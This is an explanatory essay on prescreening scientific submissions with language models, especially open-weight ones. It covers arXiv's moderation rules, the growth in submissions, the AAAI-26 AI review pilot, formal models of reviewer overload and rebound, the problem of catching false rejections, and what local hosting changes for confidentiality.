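# Screening scientific submissions with open-weight language models: what it scales and how it steers authors

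## What prescreening is and why venues are short of people to do it

Prescreening is the check that a journal, conference or preprint server makes after an author submits a paper and before peer review or posting. The screener, a person or program, decides whether the paper goes forward, goes back to the author or gets a closer look. Editors and volunteers have traditionally done this work, but there are now too many submissions for them to handle. One proposal is to have an open-weight language model, whose weights anyone can download, do the first sort. Supporters argue that a model can read every paper that arrives. Critics reply that authors will learn what the model favours and write for it, or even choose what to study to suit it.

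### From submission to decision

Journals call prescreening desk review. An editor, or someone in the editorial office, checks whether a paper is outside the journal's subject, is missing parts such as an ethics statement, contains copied text, or is so weak that it would waste a referee's time. A paper that fails gets a desk rejection. The rest go to peer review, where the editor asks a few referees, who are outside researchers and usually unpaid, to read the paper closely and report on whether the methods support the conclusions and what the work adds. The editor weighs their reports and accepts the paper, rejects it or asks for changes.

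Conferences follow much the same process, with programme chairs in place of the editor. In computer science, conferences matter as much as journals, and they work to a fixed deadline, so the chairs receive thousands of papers at once.

A preprint server shares papers before any peer review. The physicist Paul Ginsparg built the largest, arXiv, in 1991. It covers physics, mathematics, computer science and other quantitative fields. arXiv prescreens submissions through moderation, which is the only check before a paper becomes public. The moderators are volunteers with the highest degree in their field. They check whether a submission contains original research of interest to that field, meets ordinary standards of scholarly presentation, and is filed under the right subject. They can move a paper to another category or decline it. The author can appeal but gets no feedback on the work.

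Moderators do all this quickly. Ginsparg told Singh (2025) that an experienced moderator could often apply a "one look approximation to peer review". The moderator skims the abstract for signs that the author does not know the field's literature and methods. A paper that claims Einstein was wrong without addressing the evidence for relativity fails this test, while most other papers pass.

### Models, rubrics, gates and flags

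A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. It stores what it has learned in billions of numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers of closed models keep the weights and sell access to the program, while developers of open-weight models publish the weights so that anyone with the hardware can run the model. A journal can run an open-weight model, and so can an author who wants to know how the journal's model will respond.

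A prompt is the text a user gives a model. For prescreening, it would contain the venue's instructions and the paper. The instructions might include a rubric, which is a list of criteria with a scale for each, such as soundness from 1 to 4. The model returns a score for each criterion, and the venue can rank papers by those scores or set a cut-off.

A venue can ask a model to check a submission's integrity or to judge its merit. An integrity check looks for faults that a person can confirm quickly, such as leftover chatbot text offering to revise a summary, or a reference to a paper that does not exist. A literature search will usually settle the second. Merit screening assesses scientific quality, for example whether a trial had enough patients to support its conclusion or whether a new theorem matters outside a small subfield. Competent referees often disagree about such questions, so it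 is much harder to show that a screener has answered one wrongly.

A venue also has to choose whether the screener's result acts as a gate, which stops a paper automatically, or as a flag, which informs a human who then decides. Suppose a paper cites a real but obscure conference volume from 1974, and the screening program cannot find it in any database. A gate would send the paper back at once, which is a false rejection because the paper was fit for review. With a flag, an editor can look up the reference and let the paper through, but this takes editors' time, which the venue is already short of.

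### More papers, and papers that take longer to judge

arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, the server's own account of its latest rule change. The first doubling took eight years and the second took two. Growth was also faster in the second of those two years: Singh gives a figure of 26,000 for September 2025, which implies a rise of about a quarter in one year and more than half in the next.

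AI research accounts for some of the steepest growth. Submissions to cs.AI, arXiv's category for artificial intelligence, grew more than sixfold in the two years to September 2026, according to an essay critical of arXiv's response (Avasthi, 2026). Gault (2026), writing for the technology news site 404 Media, gives the sixfold figure for computer science as a whole, which is very unlikely. If submissions in other fields had held steady, computer science would have made up only about a fifth of arXiv's submissions in 2024, and its actual share was well above that.

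According to Boboris, the September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, or more than one for every five papers.

The large machine-learning conferences are under similar strain. NeurIPS had 21,575 valid submissions in 2025. ICML 2026 involved over 24,000 papers and 17,000 reviewers, according to Dudík (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*. If every paper needs three reviews, each reviewer has to write more than four on average. The figure circulating for ICLR 2027 is much higher but less reliable. In a social media post, Hiemstra (2026) put submissions at 60,000 and shared a screenshot of another user's post saying that ICLR 2027 drew more papers than all earlier ICLR conferences combined. The 60,000 is not an official count, but if it is roughly right, it is more than twice ICML's total.

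Venues are short of reviewers and moderators because each researcher now submits more papers, while the hours each volunteer can give have not increased comparably. Boboris describes a sharp increase in submissions per author per month at open repositories generally, and attributes part of it to AI tools that make some stages of research faster. Growth in the number of researchers need not cause a shortage by itself, because venues draw their reviewers and moderators from the same community that writes the papers. If the number of researchers doubled, the number of possible reviewers would roughly double too.

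Skimming also no longer works well as a way to judge papers. It worked because clumsy prose and ignorance of the field tended to go together, and language models have broken that link. Ginsparg told Singh that the abstract and single paragraphs of a machine-written paper may look reasonable, and that the fault shows only when a reader tries to follow the logic. Some of these papers make grand claims at the start and never return to them. Moderators used to skim ten to fifteen abstracts each a day. At that pace, skimming the submissions from September 2026 would have taken roughly 90 to 135 people working every day of the month.

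Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said in a statement to Gault that a relatively small share of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate part of the moderators' time. As a result, honest authors' papers can wait for days or weeks.

### arXiv's changes of rule

Over the year to October 2026, arXiv tried to reduce what its moderators have to read. Its first step, set out in the notice *Attention Authors* (2025), applied only to computer science. From 31 October 2025, anyone submitting a review article, which surveys other people's work, or a position paper, which argues for an opinion, had to show that a journal or conference had accepted it after peer review. arXiv's stated reason, quoted by 404 Media, was that language models had made papers without new results especially fast and easy to write. Computer science was receiving hundreds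 of review articles. arXiv described the change as stricter enforcement of an old rule, but in practice it leaves referees elsewhere to judge merit, and they are also in short supply.

In January 2026 arXiv began requiring first-time authors to get an endorsement from someone already established on the server, Gault reports. Previously, an academic email address had been enough to qualify a new author. Singh recounts that Ginsparg and his son asked a chatbot how to publicise a new theory of the universe. In under five minutes it produced a complete paper with figures and references, instructions for submitting it to arXiv, and advice to register with an institutional address.

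The third change, which Dietterich announced in May 2026, was a one-year ban for authors whose submission contains incontrovertible evidence that they did not check a language model's output. His examples, as 404 Media reported them, were invented references and leftover remarks by the model, including an instruction to replace illustrative data with real numbers. After the ban, he wrote, arXiv will take an author's papers only once a peer-reviewed venue has accepted them. The librarian Tay pointed out that the announcement was made in a thread on X and not on a formal arXiv page. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, later described a milder rule to CERN Courier (2026). He said that prior peer review is required in a number of cases, depending on the reason for the suspension, and that the requirement typically lapses after three peer-reviewed papers.

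The ban rests on integrity checks. A moderator can confirm that a reference is invented without judging the research, which makes the penalty easier to defend than a ban for bad science would be. But because the ban relies on these checks, an author can avoid it by deleting the chatbot's remarks and looking up the references, even if the paper has no substance. The research-integrity experts in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) approved of the ban but doubted that anyone could enforce it at scale.

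Since 1 October 2026 a submitter may send arXiv at most two papers per calendar month, and may still have no more than three active at once. Moderators could already limit prolific submitters at their discretion. Boboris explains that there used to be a practical limit on how fast anyone could write independent papers, that AI tools have put this limit in doubt, and that the monthly cap is a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools and procedures. According to a summary by the Mathstodon user theHigherGeometer (2026), the monthly count covers all subjects and includes rejected papers, but a paper counts only against the co-author who submits it. The limit of three active papers dates from 2024.

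Avasthi objects that the cap makes the flow of science into the record depend on how much time volunteer moderators have, when it should depend on how much research people do. A researcher with automated laboratory equipment and AI agents may legitimately produce more than two papers a month. The objection is stronger because rejected papers count toward the cap, so an author whose paper is wrongly rejected also loses half of that month's allowance. But the volunteers' hours are limited with or without a cap, and without a rule to ration them, the most prolific submitters take the largest share.

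So far the cap has not reduced total submissions. arXiv received a record 42,152 in October 2026, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). One month is weak evidence, and the total might have risen further without the cap. But the effect may well be modest. Co-authors can take turns as submitter, and in 2025 Ginsparg attributed the surge mainly to new submitters, many of whom may never send more than one or two papers in a month. If he was right and this is still true, limiting the most prolific authors would leave much of the growth unaffected.

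### Screening by machine is already in use

Programs already do some of this work. arXiv runs a detection algorithm to find suspect papers, and its staff and moderators also use a quality-assurance tool that marks submissions to be held for review. Ginsparg has built prototypes of further filters based on text density, the pattern of very common words, slide-like bullet points and traces of machine translation. He intends them for triage, so that people look more closely at papers with these features. This closer review should not hurt authors who only used a model to tidy up their English.

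Commercial publishers also use software to screen manuscripts. Frontiers introduced its Artificial Intelligence Review Assistant, AIRA, to its journals in 2020. At that time it could make up to 20 recommendations on a manuscript within seconds, covering matters such as language quality, the integrity of figures, plagiarism and conflicts of interest. Springer Nature announced two tools in 2024. Geppetto divides a paper into sections, checks whether the text is consistent across them, and scores the likelihood that a machine generated it. Staff then check papers with high scores. The publisher credited Geppetto with finding hundreds of fake papers soon after submission. SnappShot searches images of gels and blots, two common kinds of laboratory result in biology, for duplicates. Most of these checks concern integrity, and in most of them the program flags possible problems and a person decides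 what to do.

Some conference rules depend on detecting the use of language models. The chairs of ICLR 2026 required authors to disclose such use and made undisclosed use a possible ground for desk rejection. Reviewers also use the models, whether or not the rules permit it. Dudík describes an experiment at ICML 2026 that assigned reviewers either to a policy banning all use of language models or to one allowing limited help. In a later survey with 1,486 responses, 22.5% of those under the ban said that they had used one anyway. Some researchers oppose AI reviewing, including Hiemstra, who calls it "completely insane" and would prefer conferences that invite their speakers.

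arXiv's experience suggests that flags by themselves do not cure a shortage of people. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that the rejection rate has climbed and that the number of papers held for review has climbed faster still, which puts a major strain on staff and volunteers. Every held paper still needs someone to read it. He added that possible tools are not hard to come by. The labour lies in testing them and fitting them into a working system, and they do not stay useful for long, because AI tools improve and users react to whatever arXiv puts in place.

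## The argument that machine screening scales and human screening does not

The case for letting a model do the first sort rests on four premises:

1. Submissions grow faster than the number of people able to screen them.
2. A model costs little per paper, and a venue that needs more capacity can buy it.
3. The model separates papers fit for review from unfit ones well enough to help.
4. People can catch the model's mistakes later.

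If all four are true, a venue that relies on human screeners falls further behind every year, while one that uses a model does not. How accurately models sort papers must be measured, and it varies with the model and the task. The other premises can be tested largely without knowing that accuracy, although most of the claimed benefits of cheap screening depend on it.

### Submissions and the supply of screeners

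Achim (2026) notes in *The Verification Bottleneck* that Elsevier's submissions rose by about 20% in 2025, to more than 4.2 million, and Springer Nature's by more than 30%, to 3.1 million. By comparison, scientific publications grew by 4 to 6% a year over much of the twentieth century. Reviewers have meanwhile become harder to recruit. In one large submission system, invitations to review more than doubled over eight years, while the share accepted fell from 43% in 2018 to 22% in 2024. With about twice the invitations and half the acceptance rate, the number of reviews seems to have stayed roughly level or grown modestly while the number of papers climbed.

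Conferences do seem to be able to scale human screening, at least by headcount. The AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence received more than 30,000 initial submissions for 2026, about twice as many as the year before. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the conference recruited over 28,000 committee members, nearly three times as many as the year before. However, *Let Papers Flow*, a position paper by He and colleagues (2026), points out that NeurIPS 2025 found 20,518 reviewers, nearly one for each paper, but that its chairs linked recruitment on this scale to less experienced reviewers and noisier judgements.

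The source of the extra papers also matters. *Science Utopia?* (2026) simulates a research community and finds that when more researchers join, submissions rise substantially but reviews per active reviewer stay close to the baseline after ten years (the two figures are 2.07 and 2.25). Resubmitted papers and tools that let each author write more add work without adding reviewers. Achim cites an estimate that researchers who adopted language models produced 24 to 89% more manuscripts, depending on the field and the researcher. The first premise therefore holds best where output per author is rising, as arXiv says it is, and less well where a field is only gaining researchers.

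### What a model costs

The figures below are for a hypothetical server that receives 40,400 papers a month, close to arXiv's total for September 2026. They assume that a person takes ten minutes per paper and works 160 hours a month, and that a model costs $1 per paper. The last row also assumes that the model flags one paper in ten for a person to read.

| | 40,400 papers a month | 80,800 papers a month |
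|---|---|---|
| People read everything | about 6,700 hours, or 42 full-time people | about 13,500 hours, or 84 full-time people |
| A model reads everything | $40,400 | $80,800 |
| People read only what the model flags | about 670 hours, or 4 full-time people | about 1,350 hours, or 8 full-time people |

The costs of model and human screening both double when the number of submissions doubles. The argument holds without economies of scale because a venue with the money can buy twice as much computing within days, whereas doubling its human screening would require finding, training and keeping another 42 people with the right expertise. Most venues do not pay their screeners at all.

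The last row supports the argument less well, because people still have to read the flagged papers, and the number of those also doubles. To keep the human work constant, the venue would have to flag one paper in twenty instead of one in ten, and so let through or reject more papers without anyone reading them.

A dollar a paper is realistic, but the price depends on how thoroughly the model reads. *AI-assisted Reviewing is Necessary and Should be Open* (Tan, 2026) tested several ways of running Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model, on four papers that already had 52 comments from another reviewing tool. A single prompt cost about $0.30 a paper and matched none of those comments. The most thorough method, which kept a running summary to help the model find contradictions many pages apart, cost about $4 a paper and matched 44%. Four papers are too few to rank the methods. Still, a venue that budgets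 for the cheapest method may get little from it, and at $4 a paper the monthly bill in the example would be about $162,000.

### The AAAI-26 pilot

AAAI tested throughput on live submissions in autumn 2025. Biswas and colleagues report that all 22,977 papers that entered full review in the main track received one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. The system produced all the AI reviews in less than 24 hours. They cost less than $1 a paper, or less than $23,000 in total, and OpenAI donated the credits.

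The organisers used GPT-5, OpenAI's proprietary model. A program first converted each PDF into text with readable equations and tables. GPT-5 then assessed the paper in five stages, covering its story (the problem, the gap in earlier work and whether the evidence supports the main claim), presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code to check the mathematics and search the web for related work. Finally, it drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. A second model flagged reviews with possible problems, such as offensive language or clues to an author's identity, and the organisers read the flagged reviews. They have not published the exact prompts, partly so that authors cannot optimise papers for them.

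Authors, reviewers and chairs could fill in a questionnaire about each review, human or AI, rating statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The organisers received 5,834 responses, of which 2,009 concerned AI reviews. On average, respondents rated the AI reviews higher than the human ones on six of nine criteria. The widest gaps were for identifying technical errors (0.67 points) and raising points the respondent had not considered (0.61). Respondents rated the AI reviews worse for dwelling on minor issues (0.38), making technical errors of their own (0.22) and offering wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11). 53.9% judged the AI reviews useful and 20.2% judged them not useful.

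These ratings are probably somewhat too favourable. People chose whether to respond, and authors favoured the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did. The authors were comparing a review that carried no verdict with human reviews that could lead to rejection. The committee members' answers are more relevant to screening. Among them, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found concerns a person would have had difficulty catching, 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a person would likely have caught, and only 13.8% said that it had changed their view of the paper. In the written comments, the most common complaint was poor judgement of novelty, significance and impact.

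The team also planted 783 errors, one at a time, in copies of 120 papers from the previous year's conference. A single prompt caught 43% of them and the full system caught 64%, doing best on correctness (76%) and worst on significance (45%). The test measures how many errors the system misses but not how often it would object to something sound, which a venue would need to know before letting it reject papers.

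The AI reviews did not give scores or recommendations, replace any human reviewer or block any paper. The pilot is good evidence that a model can read a large conference's submissions in a day for little money, and that many people find the reviews useful, but not that a model can safely decide which submissions go forward. It also did not use an open-weight model.

### Three models of overload

Authors screen their own work before submitting it, taking into account its chances of acceptance. The number of submissions therefore depends on how venues judge them, so speed alone may not be enough for machine screening to scale.

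Bergstrom and Gross (2025), in *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review*, build a mathematical model around an author's decision whether to submit. Each author has one manuscript and a rough private sense of its quality. Submitting it to a selective journal costs *c*, including the delay, and acceptance brings a reward *v*. The author submits only if the chance of acceptance is at least *c*/*v*, so a one-in-five chance is enough if the reward is worth five times the cost. The journal has room for a fixed share of all manuscripts. It gives each submission a review score, equal to the paper's true quality plus random error, and accepts the papers that score above a cut-off.

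If the reviews become noisier, weak papers have a better chance against strong ones, so more authors find it worth submitting. The best reviewers can't handle all the extra papers, so the journal turns to less qualified people or asks the same people to do more. The scores then become noisier still, and even more authors submit.

Bergstrom and Gross do not think this loop is likely to run until every author submits everything. Their model includes desk rejection by an editor who sometimes errs, but no AI reviewer. In the model, desk rejection at a single journal leaves authors, readers and reviewers all better off, and the benefit shrinks as the editor's judgement becomes less accurate. A language model used for prescreening would take the editor's place, and its value would depend on its accuracy in the same way.

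Liu and Tan (2026), in *AI-Assisted Reviewing is Necessary for Avoiding the Review Death Spiral*, extend this work and reach a more alarming result. They write the noise in reviews as

σ²(S) = σ₀² × (1 + α × max(0, S/K − 1))

where S is the share of authors who submit, K is the reviewers' capacity, σ₀² is the noise when reviewers are not overloaded, and α sets how fast noise grows with overload. They then look for a stable value of S, at which the share of authors who find it worthwhile to submit is the share that everyone expected. As writing tools make submission cheaper, S rises slowly and then jumps to nearly 1. This is the "death spiral".

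In their baseline, which represents the time before AI tools, submission costs 0.20, 53% of authors submit, and accepted papers have an average quality of 0.447 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the cost falls to 0.08 and capacity and noise rise slightly, nearly all authors submit and average quality drops to 0.346. From there, roughly halving σ₀² restores the healthy state, but doubling the reviewers' capacity does not, because σ₀² is unchanged and weak papers still have a fair chance.

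Liu and Tan conclude that only more precise reviewing can save the system, and that only AI can provide that precision at scale. The claim about AI is an assumption. Their best scenario sets σ₀² to 0.02 instead of 0.06, but that value is not based on any measurement of an AI reviewer. Their examples of tools that improve precision are better matching of papers to reviewers, structured rubrics and calibration. They class automated screening with the tools that add capacity, and in their model such tools cannot reverse a collapse. So a prescreening model would help only if it also made the venue's judgements more accurate.

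"Collapse" is also a strong word for this result. The average quality of all papers in the model is 0.286, so accepted papers, which average 0.346, are still better than a random draw. Liu and Tan acknowledge that they did not calibrate their distribution of paper quality to any real venue.

Bhargava, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Fire with Fire*, treat the journal as a queue. Their paper appeared in *Management Science*, whose own submissions rose by 22% in 2025. If λ papers arrive each month and reviewers can handle μ, the average time to a decision is 1/(μ − λ) months. If μ is 100, the average is a twentieth of a month with 80 arrivals, a fifth with 95, and a whole month with 99. The authors call this a capacity cliff, because a small rise in submissions can cause long delays at a journal near its limit.

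Their remedy is an AI review that the journal produces and shows to every human reviewer, together with the author's reply. Each reviewer then gives the AI review a weight ω and their own opinion the rest. Because all the reviewers see the same AI review, its errors enter all their reports, and adding more reviewers does not average them out. The variance of the panel's combined error is

ω²A + (1 − ω)²B

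where A is the error variance of the AI review and B that of the reviewers' own opinions, averaged. In the paper's example, three reviewers without AI have a combined error variance of 0.476. Two reviewers who share the same total time and give the AI a weight of one fifth reach 0.463, even though the AI alone, at 2.0, is less accurate than any one of them.

That gain is small, and it comes from the additional opinion rather than the smaller panel. By the same formula, three reviewers with the same AI review would bring the error variance to about 0.385. A gate would correspond to ω = 1, which the model excludes. Its error variance would be the AI's own 2.0, more than four times that of the human panel.

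The example also generously assumes that the AI's errors have no consistent direction and are independent of the reviewers' errors. A model that regularly overrates polished prose or underrates unfamiliar methods would violate this assumption. Bhargava and colleagues say they do not model such bias, and they would not let the AI recommend acceptance or rejection.

### Absorbing the papers or rationing them

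*Let Papers Flow* goes furthest in welcoming the extra papers. It urges AI conferences to let machines make the first pass over every submission, checking policy compliance, extracting claims, looking for missing comparisons, running code and grouping overlapping papers. People would handle the papers the system escalates and keep final authority. He and colleagues see value in the extra papers because, when writing takes less effort, researchers share replications and narrow but useful observations that they used to leave unpublished.

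They support the proposal with a cost comparison. Let ordinary human review take *h* hours per paper and an escalated paper take *H* hours, which is longer because those papers are harder. Let *w* be the value of an hour of trusted human time. Machine-first review is then cheaper if the share of papers it escalates is below

h/H − (computing cost + average cost of errors) / (H × w)

Suppose a person takes 3 hours to screen an ordinary paper and 5 hours to screen an escalated one, an hour of their time costs $50, and computing costs $1 per paper. If the machine makes no errors, it can escalate almost 60% of papers and still cost less than human screening. If it wrongly clears 5% of papers and each of these costs the field $1,000, the limit drops to about 40%.

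He and colleagues argue that as human attention becomes scarcer, *w* rises and the second term becomes negligible. This holds only if the harm from an error stays fixed while *w* rises. Much of the harm from a bad paper is the time readers waste on it, and that time becomes more valuable too. The formula also counts only papers that the machine wrongly clears or needlessly escalates. It has no term for false rejections, so a venue that wanted to use the system to reject papers would have to add one.

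Avasthi, who objected to arXiv's cap because it ties the scientific record to volunteers' time, thinks any system in which a person reads every submission was going to break eventually. In Avasthi's view, machines should check whether the methods support the claims and whether the statistics can be recomputed from the data, and papers that come with their raw data, code and version history should move quickly, because honest researchers already have these records and they are much harder to fake at scale. This would help against papers with no real research behind them, but less against an automated system that runs real experiments and reports trivial results, since its records are genuine.

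Others would rather reduce the number of papers to review. *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* (2026) argues that a quota makes authors choose among their own manuscripts, using knowledge the venue lacks. There is some evidence that authors judge their own papers well. At ICML, their rankings of their own papers predicted later citations better than the review scores did. *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?* (2026) proposes a lottery in which authors accept a chance of random rejection before review. If lighter workloads improve reviewing enough, better decisions on the remaining papers outweigh the loss of a few good ones.

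Liu and Tan answer that limits on submissions do not make reviews more precise, and that quotas favour established researchers over newcomers. The point about newcomers is fair, but the point about precision is only partly right. In their own equation, a quota that keeps S below K removes all the noise from overload but leaves the base noise unchanged.

### Cheap screening may invite more papers

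When a service becomes cheaper or faster, people use it more, which can cancel some or all of the saving. Economists call this a rebound effect. In *Certification under Cheap Generation*, Bichler and Gopal (2026) work out when the rebound cancels the benefit of prescreening. AI shortens the wait for review only if the time it saves reviewers, plus the load it removes by filtering out papers, exceeds the load from additional papers that get through. If a screener removes 300 papers a month but 300 more than before get past it, the reviewers are no better off.

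An accurate screener has the opposite effect. In the model, someone submits a flawed paper if the chance of getting past the screener, multiplied by the value of reaching review, exceeds the cost of producing the paper. Catching more flawed papers lowers that chance, which discourages people from submitting them.

This deterrent does not apply to papers that are correct but unimportant, because a validity check will pass them. Such papers may be a large part of the problem. Submissions to the journal *Organization Science* rose by about 42% after the release of ChatGPT, and Bichler and Gopal cite evidence that editors rejected much of the increase for lack of contribution rather than technical error. Merit screening could stop these papers, but it could also stop good ones. The main version of the model assumes that the screener never removes a genuine contribution.

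Fast screening may also encourage authors to submit papers that are less likely to be accepted. In Bergstrom and Gross's model, the cost of submitting includes the time lost while waiting, so a failed attempt costs the author much less if a program returns the rejection within minutes instead of weeks. When acceptance is worth 100 and an attempt costs 20, authors need at least a 20% chance of acceptance to make submitting worthwhile. If the cost falls to 10, a 10% chance is enough.

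*Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences* (2026) proposes that authors could let a program reject their paper without any person seeing it. It presents this as an advantage because it would spare authors embarrassment and lower the barrier to submitting. This would help a nervous doctoral student, but it would be just as convenient for someone with forty machine-generated manuscripts.

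Authors can also run a screening tool themselves before they submit. *The Value of Peer Review and the Reward to Reputation* (2026) discusses Garicano's prediction that authors will do this until "the AI referee will find nothing new". Some of this is welcome, because authors would fix real errors, but the venue's screener would then stop fewer papers and the human workload would gradually rise again. The paper also finds that whether AI adds more papers or more reviewing capacity depends on conditions.

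Achim similarly finds that the benefit of screening depends on its accuracy. In that model, ambitious work used to be demanding enough to discourage weaker researchers from imitating it. As production gets easier, so does imitation, and past a certain point the amount of verified knowledge stops growing and may fall, even if the editor assigns reviewers as well as possible. More informative screening at the start relieves the problem because it helps the editor tell the papers apart again, whereas screening that only uses fewer resources would not.

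These results are all theoretical, and the size of the rebound at a real venue is still unknown. But all of them predict a large rebound if the screener is quick, free to the author and easy to get past.

### Which mistakes come to light later

If a screener lets through a paper with invented data, referees may notice before publication or readers may notice afterwards, and the venue can retract the paper. A false rejection is much harder to detect because no referee sees the paper. Its author is best placed to know that it was fit for review, but editors have reason to discount the author's opinion because nearly every rejected author thinks the same.

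Authors can appeal, which takes up the human time that screening was meant to save. A venue can also check a sample of rejections. *Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences* proposes logging every rejection made by AI alone, with its scores, model version and justification, so that auditors can look for systematic bias.

Rereading a random sample of rejected papers can estimate a screener's error rate, but it corrects few of the errors. Suppose a screener rejects 8,000 papers a month, 160 of them (2%) wrongly. Someone who rereads 200 of the 8,000 at random will find about four mistakes, and the other 156 wrongly rejected papers will stay rejected. Four mistakes in 200 are also compatible with a true error rate from about 0.5% to 5%, so the venue would know only that it wrongly rejects about 40 to 400 papers a month. Even that estimate is reliable only for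 integrity checks, because a second reader can rarely prove the model wrong about merit.

Authors have also always been able to send a paper elsewhere, where a different editor may judge it differently. This would help less if many venues used the same model, because a paper that the model misjudged once would probably be misjudged again. The errors that Bhargava and colleagues describe as shared within one panel of reviewers would then be shared across a whole field.

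The fourth premise is therefore much safer to assume for papers that a screener wrongly lets through than for papers it wrongly stops. To catch wrongly stopped papers reliably, a person has to check before the rejection goes out, which takes the hours in the last row of the table. Even Tan, who calls AI reviewing the only scalable path to more precise review, advises caution about using it for gatekeeping and considers human oversight essential there.

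## What changes when the screening model's weights are public

AAAI's reviewing system used private weights and unpublished prompts, but a venue can open one without the other. Tan, for example, released prompts that anyone can read and edit but tested them on a closed model. Proposals for "open" screening often confuse whether the weights and prompts are public with whether the model runs on the venue's own computers and whether its developer has released its training text.

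### Four kinds of openness

| | What it allows | What it does not guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Anyone can keep and run an exact copy of the model | Confidentiality, because the copy may run on someone else's server |
| Published prompt and rubric | Authors can see the criteria, and critics can dispute them | Reproducible scores, because the model may be closed or may have changed |
| Local hosting | Manuscripts stay on the venue's computers | Outside scrutiny of the screener |
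| Open training data | Researchers can look for what shaped the model's judgements | Good judgements |

Confidentiality depends on where the model runs. A venue that runs an open-weight model on a rented cloud service sends manuscripts to another company's computers, just as it would with a closed model hosted by its supplier. A supplier could instead install a closed model on the venue's own hardware under contract. Open weights help with confidentiality mainly by letting a venue host a model without negotiating such a contract.

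Publishers sometimes use "closed" in a different sense. John Benjamins' *AI policy* lets reviewers polish their reports' wording with an AI tool only if the tool is "secure and closed", so that none of the text ends up in a training set. An open-weight model running on an office computer with no network connection would meet that condition.

Open training data matters most when someone tests a screener. If the model was trained on the published versions of the test papers, it may recognise the successful ones instead of judging them. Researchers can search for those papers only if they have the training text as well as the weights. Google and Alibaba release the weights of their Gemma and Qwen models without the training text, so a venue that uses these models gets the other benefits of openness but cannot run this search.

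### What a venue gains from its own copy

Small journals have practical reasons to want a private model. In gail's thread *Using AI in submissions to check they have met journal criteria*, on the support forum of the Public Knowledge Project, a maker of journal software, an editor asks for a tool to tell authors whether their papers meet the journal's criteria. The editor does not want the papers to feed anyone's language model and asks whether one can run "off grid". A member of the project's team suggests a plugin that would collect the author's consent and send the paper to a model on a rented server. This would keep the paper away from AI companies, but not from the company that owns the server.

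*Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences*, by the independent researcher Rodrigo Boos, mainly argues that a journal with its own model does not have to rely on a commercial supplier's promise not to keep submissions. Boos uses Anthropic's terms as an example. Anthropic's standard programming interface does not retain conversations by default, and some customers can sign a stricter agreement. Even under that agreement, the company may keep material for up to two years if its systems flag a policy violation, and a legitimate paper on a dangerous pathogen could conceivably trigger such a flag.

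A local copy also stays the same until the venue replaces it. Suppose a journal uses a hosted model and passes papers that score at least 3.5 out of 5. If the supplier releases an update that raises scores by 0.2, papers that would have scored 3.3 now pass, although the journal has not changed its standard and may not know about the update. Some suppliers offer dated versions that they promise not to change, which reduces this problem until they retire the version.

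With a fixed copy of the model, a venue can investigate complaints. If an author objects eight months after a rejection, the venue can run the same model on the same file. It can also change one thing, such as the style of English, and see whether the score changes. To do this, it needs a record of each run. Boos would store the full prompt, the model's exact build, the time and the sampling settings, which control how random the model's output is. Outsiders can repeat the check only if the venue gives them the prompt and settings as well as the model's name.

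Free weights save the most money for venues with the most submissions. Suppose a suitable computer costs $3,000 and lasts four years. In that time, a journal with 300 submissions a year would spend only $1,200 on a closed model at $1 a paper, less than the price of the computer. A preprint server with 40,400 submissions a month would spend about $1.9 million. If a local machine took three minutes per paper, three machines could handle that load for $9,000, plus electricity and staff. A small journal would choose a local model mainly for confidentiality and control.

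Cheap hardware also limits the choice of model. Boos suggests Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters or Qwen3 with 14 or 32 billion. Storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of the usual 16 shrinks the Gemma model from about 54 gigabytes to 13.5, small enough for a single high-end consumer graphics card. The largest open-weight models need far more memory. Boos accepts that models of this size are behind the best commercial ones on subtle reasoning, so the screener a poorer venue can afford may not be very good.

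Someone must also test the screening model. According to EIFL, a non-profit that works with libraries, the Directory of Open Access Journals advises journals to disclose their AI tools, validate them and have people check the results. Publishing the weights lets outsiders do the testing but does not fund it.

### What the confidentiality rules allow

Much of the case for local models starts from funders' rules for grant reviewers. *The Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Technologies is Prohibited* (2023), from the US National Institutes of Health, is the strictest. It bars the agency's reviewers from using language models to analyse applications or write critiques. The agency's reason is that AI tools offer no guarantee of where data will go or who will see or use it.

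A model on a disconnected laptop does not upload the material it reads, but NIH's ban on AI critiques still covers it. The ban applies to language models in general, whereas NIH's warning about uploading material refers to online tools. NIH may make exceptions for technology that a reviewer needs for accessibility, but the notice has no exception for local models. Several scientists raised offline models on NIH's blog, according to STM Publishing News' *Science funding agencies say no to using AI for peer review*, and Markin (2025) mentions observers who think the prohibition will not last because such models exist. It was still in force in May 2026, when NIH (2026) reminded researchers that peer reviewers may not use generative AI for their critiques.

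The US National Science Foundation (NSF) is less restrictive. Its *Notice to Research Community* (2023) forbids reviewers to upload proposals to "non-approved" generative AI tools and treats anything they enter into a tool outside NSF's firewall as entering the public domain. Read literally, this also rules out a model on a reviewer's own laptop. But NSF could approve a tool and run it behind its firewall. *NSF Restricts Use of AI in Grant Proposal Reviews* (Taylor, 2023) reported that NSF had approved none when the notice came out.

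Both notices restrict what individual reviewers do with material an institution has entrusted to them, and neither governs journals or preprint servers. A venue that screens papers on its own computers does not send them to a third party, so the notices support local hosting by analogy. Boos acknowledges this when he calls his compliance voluntary.

For journals, the more relevant text is *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Decision Making* (2021) from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises publishers and editors. COPE accepts the use of AI to check quality and move papers through peer review, but recommends that an editor be directly involved in any acceptance or rejection. It also holds that authors have a right to know where a journal uses automation or AI in decisions, and that they can challenge such a decision through the usual procedure.

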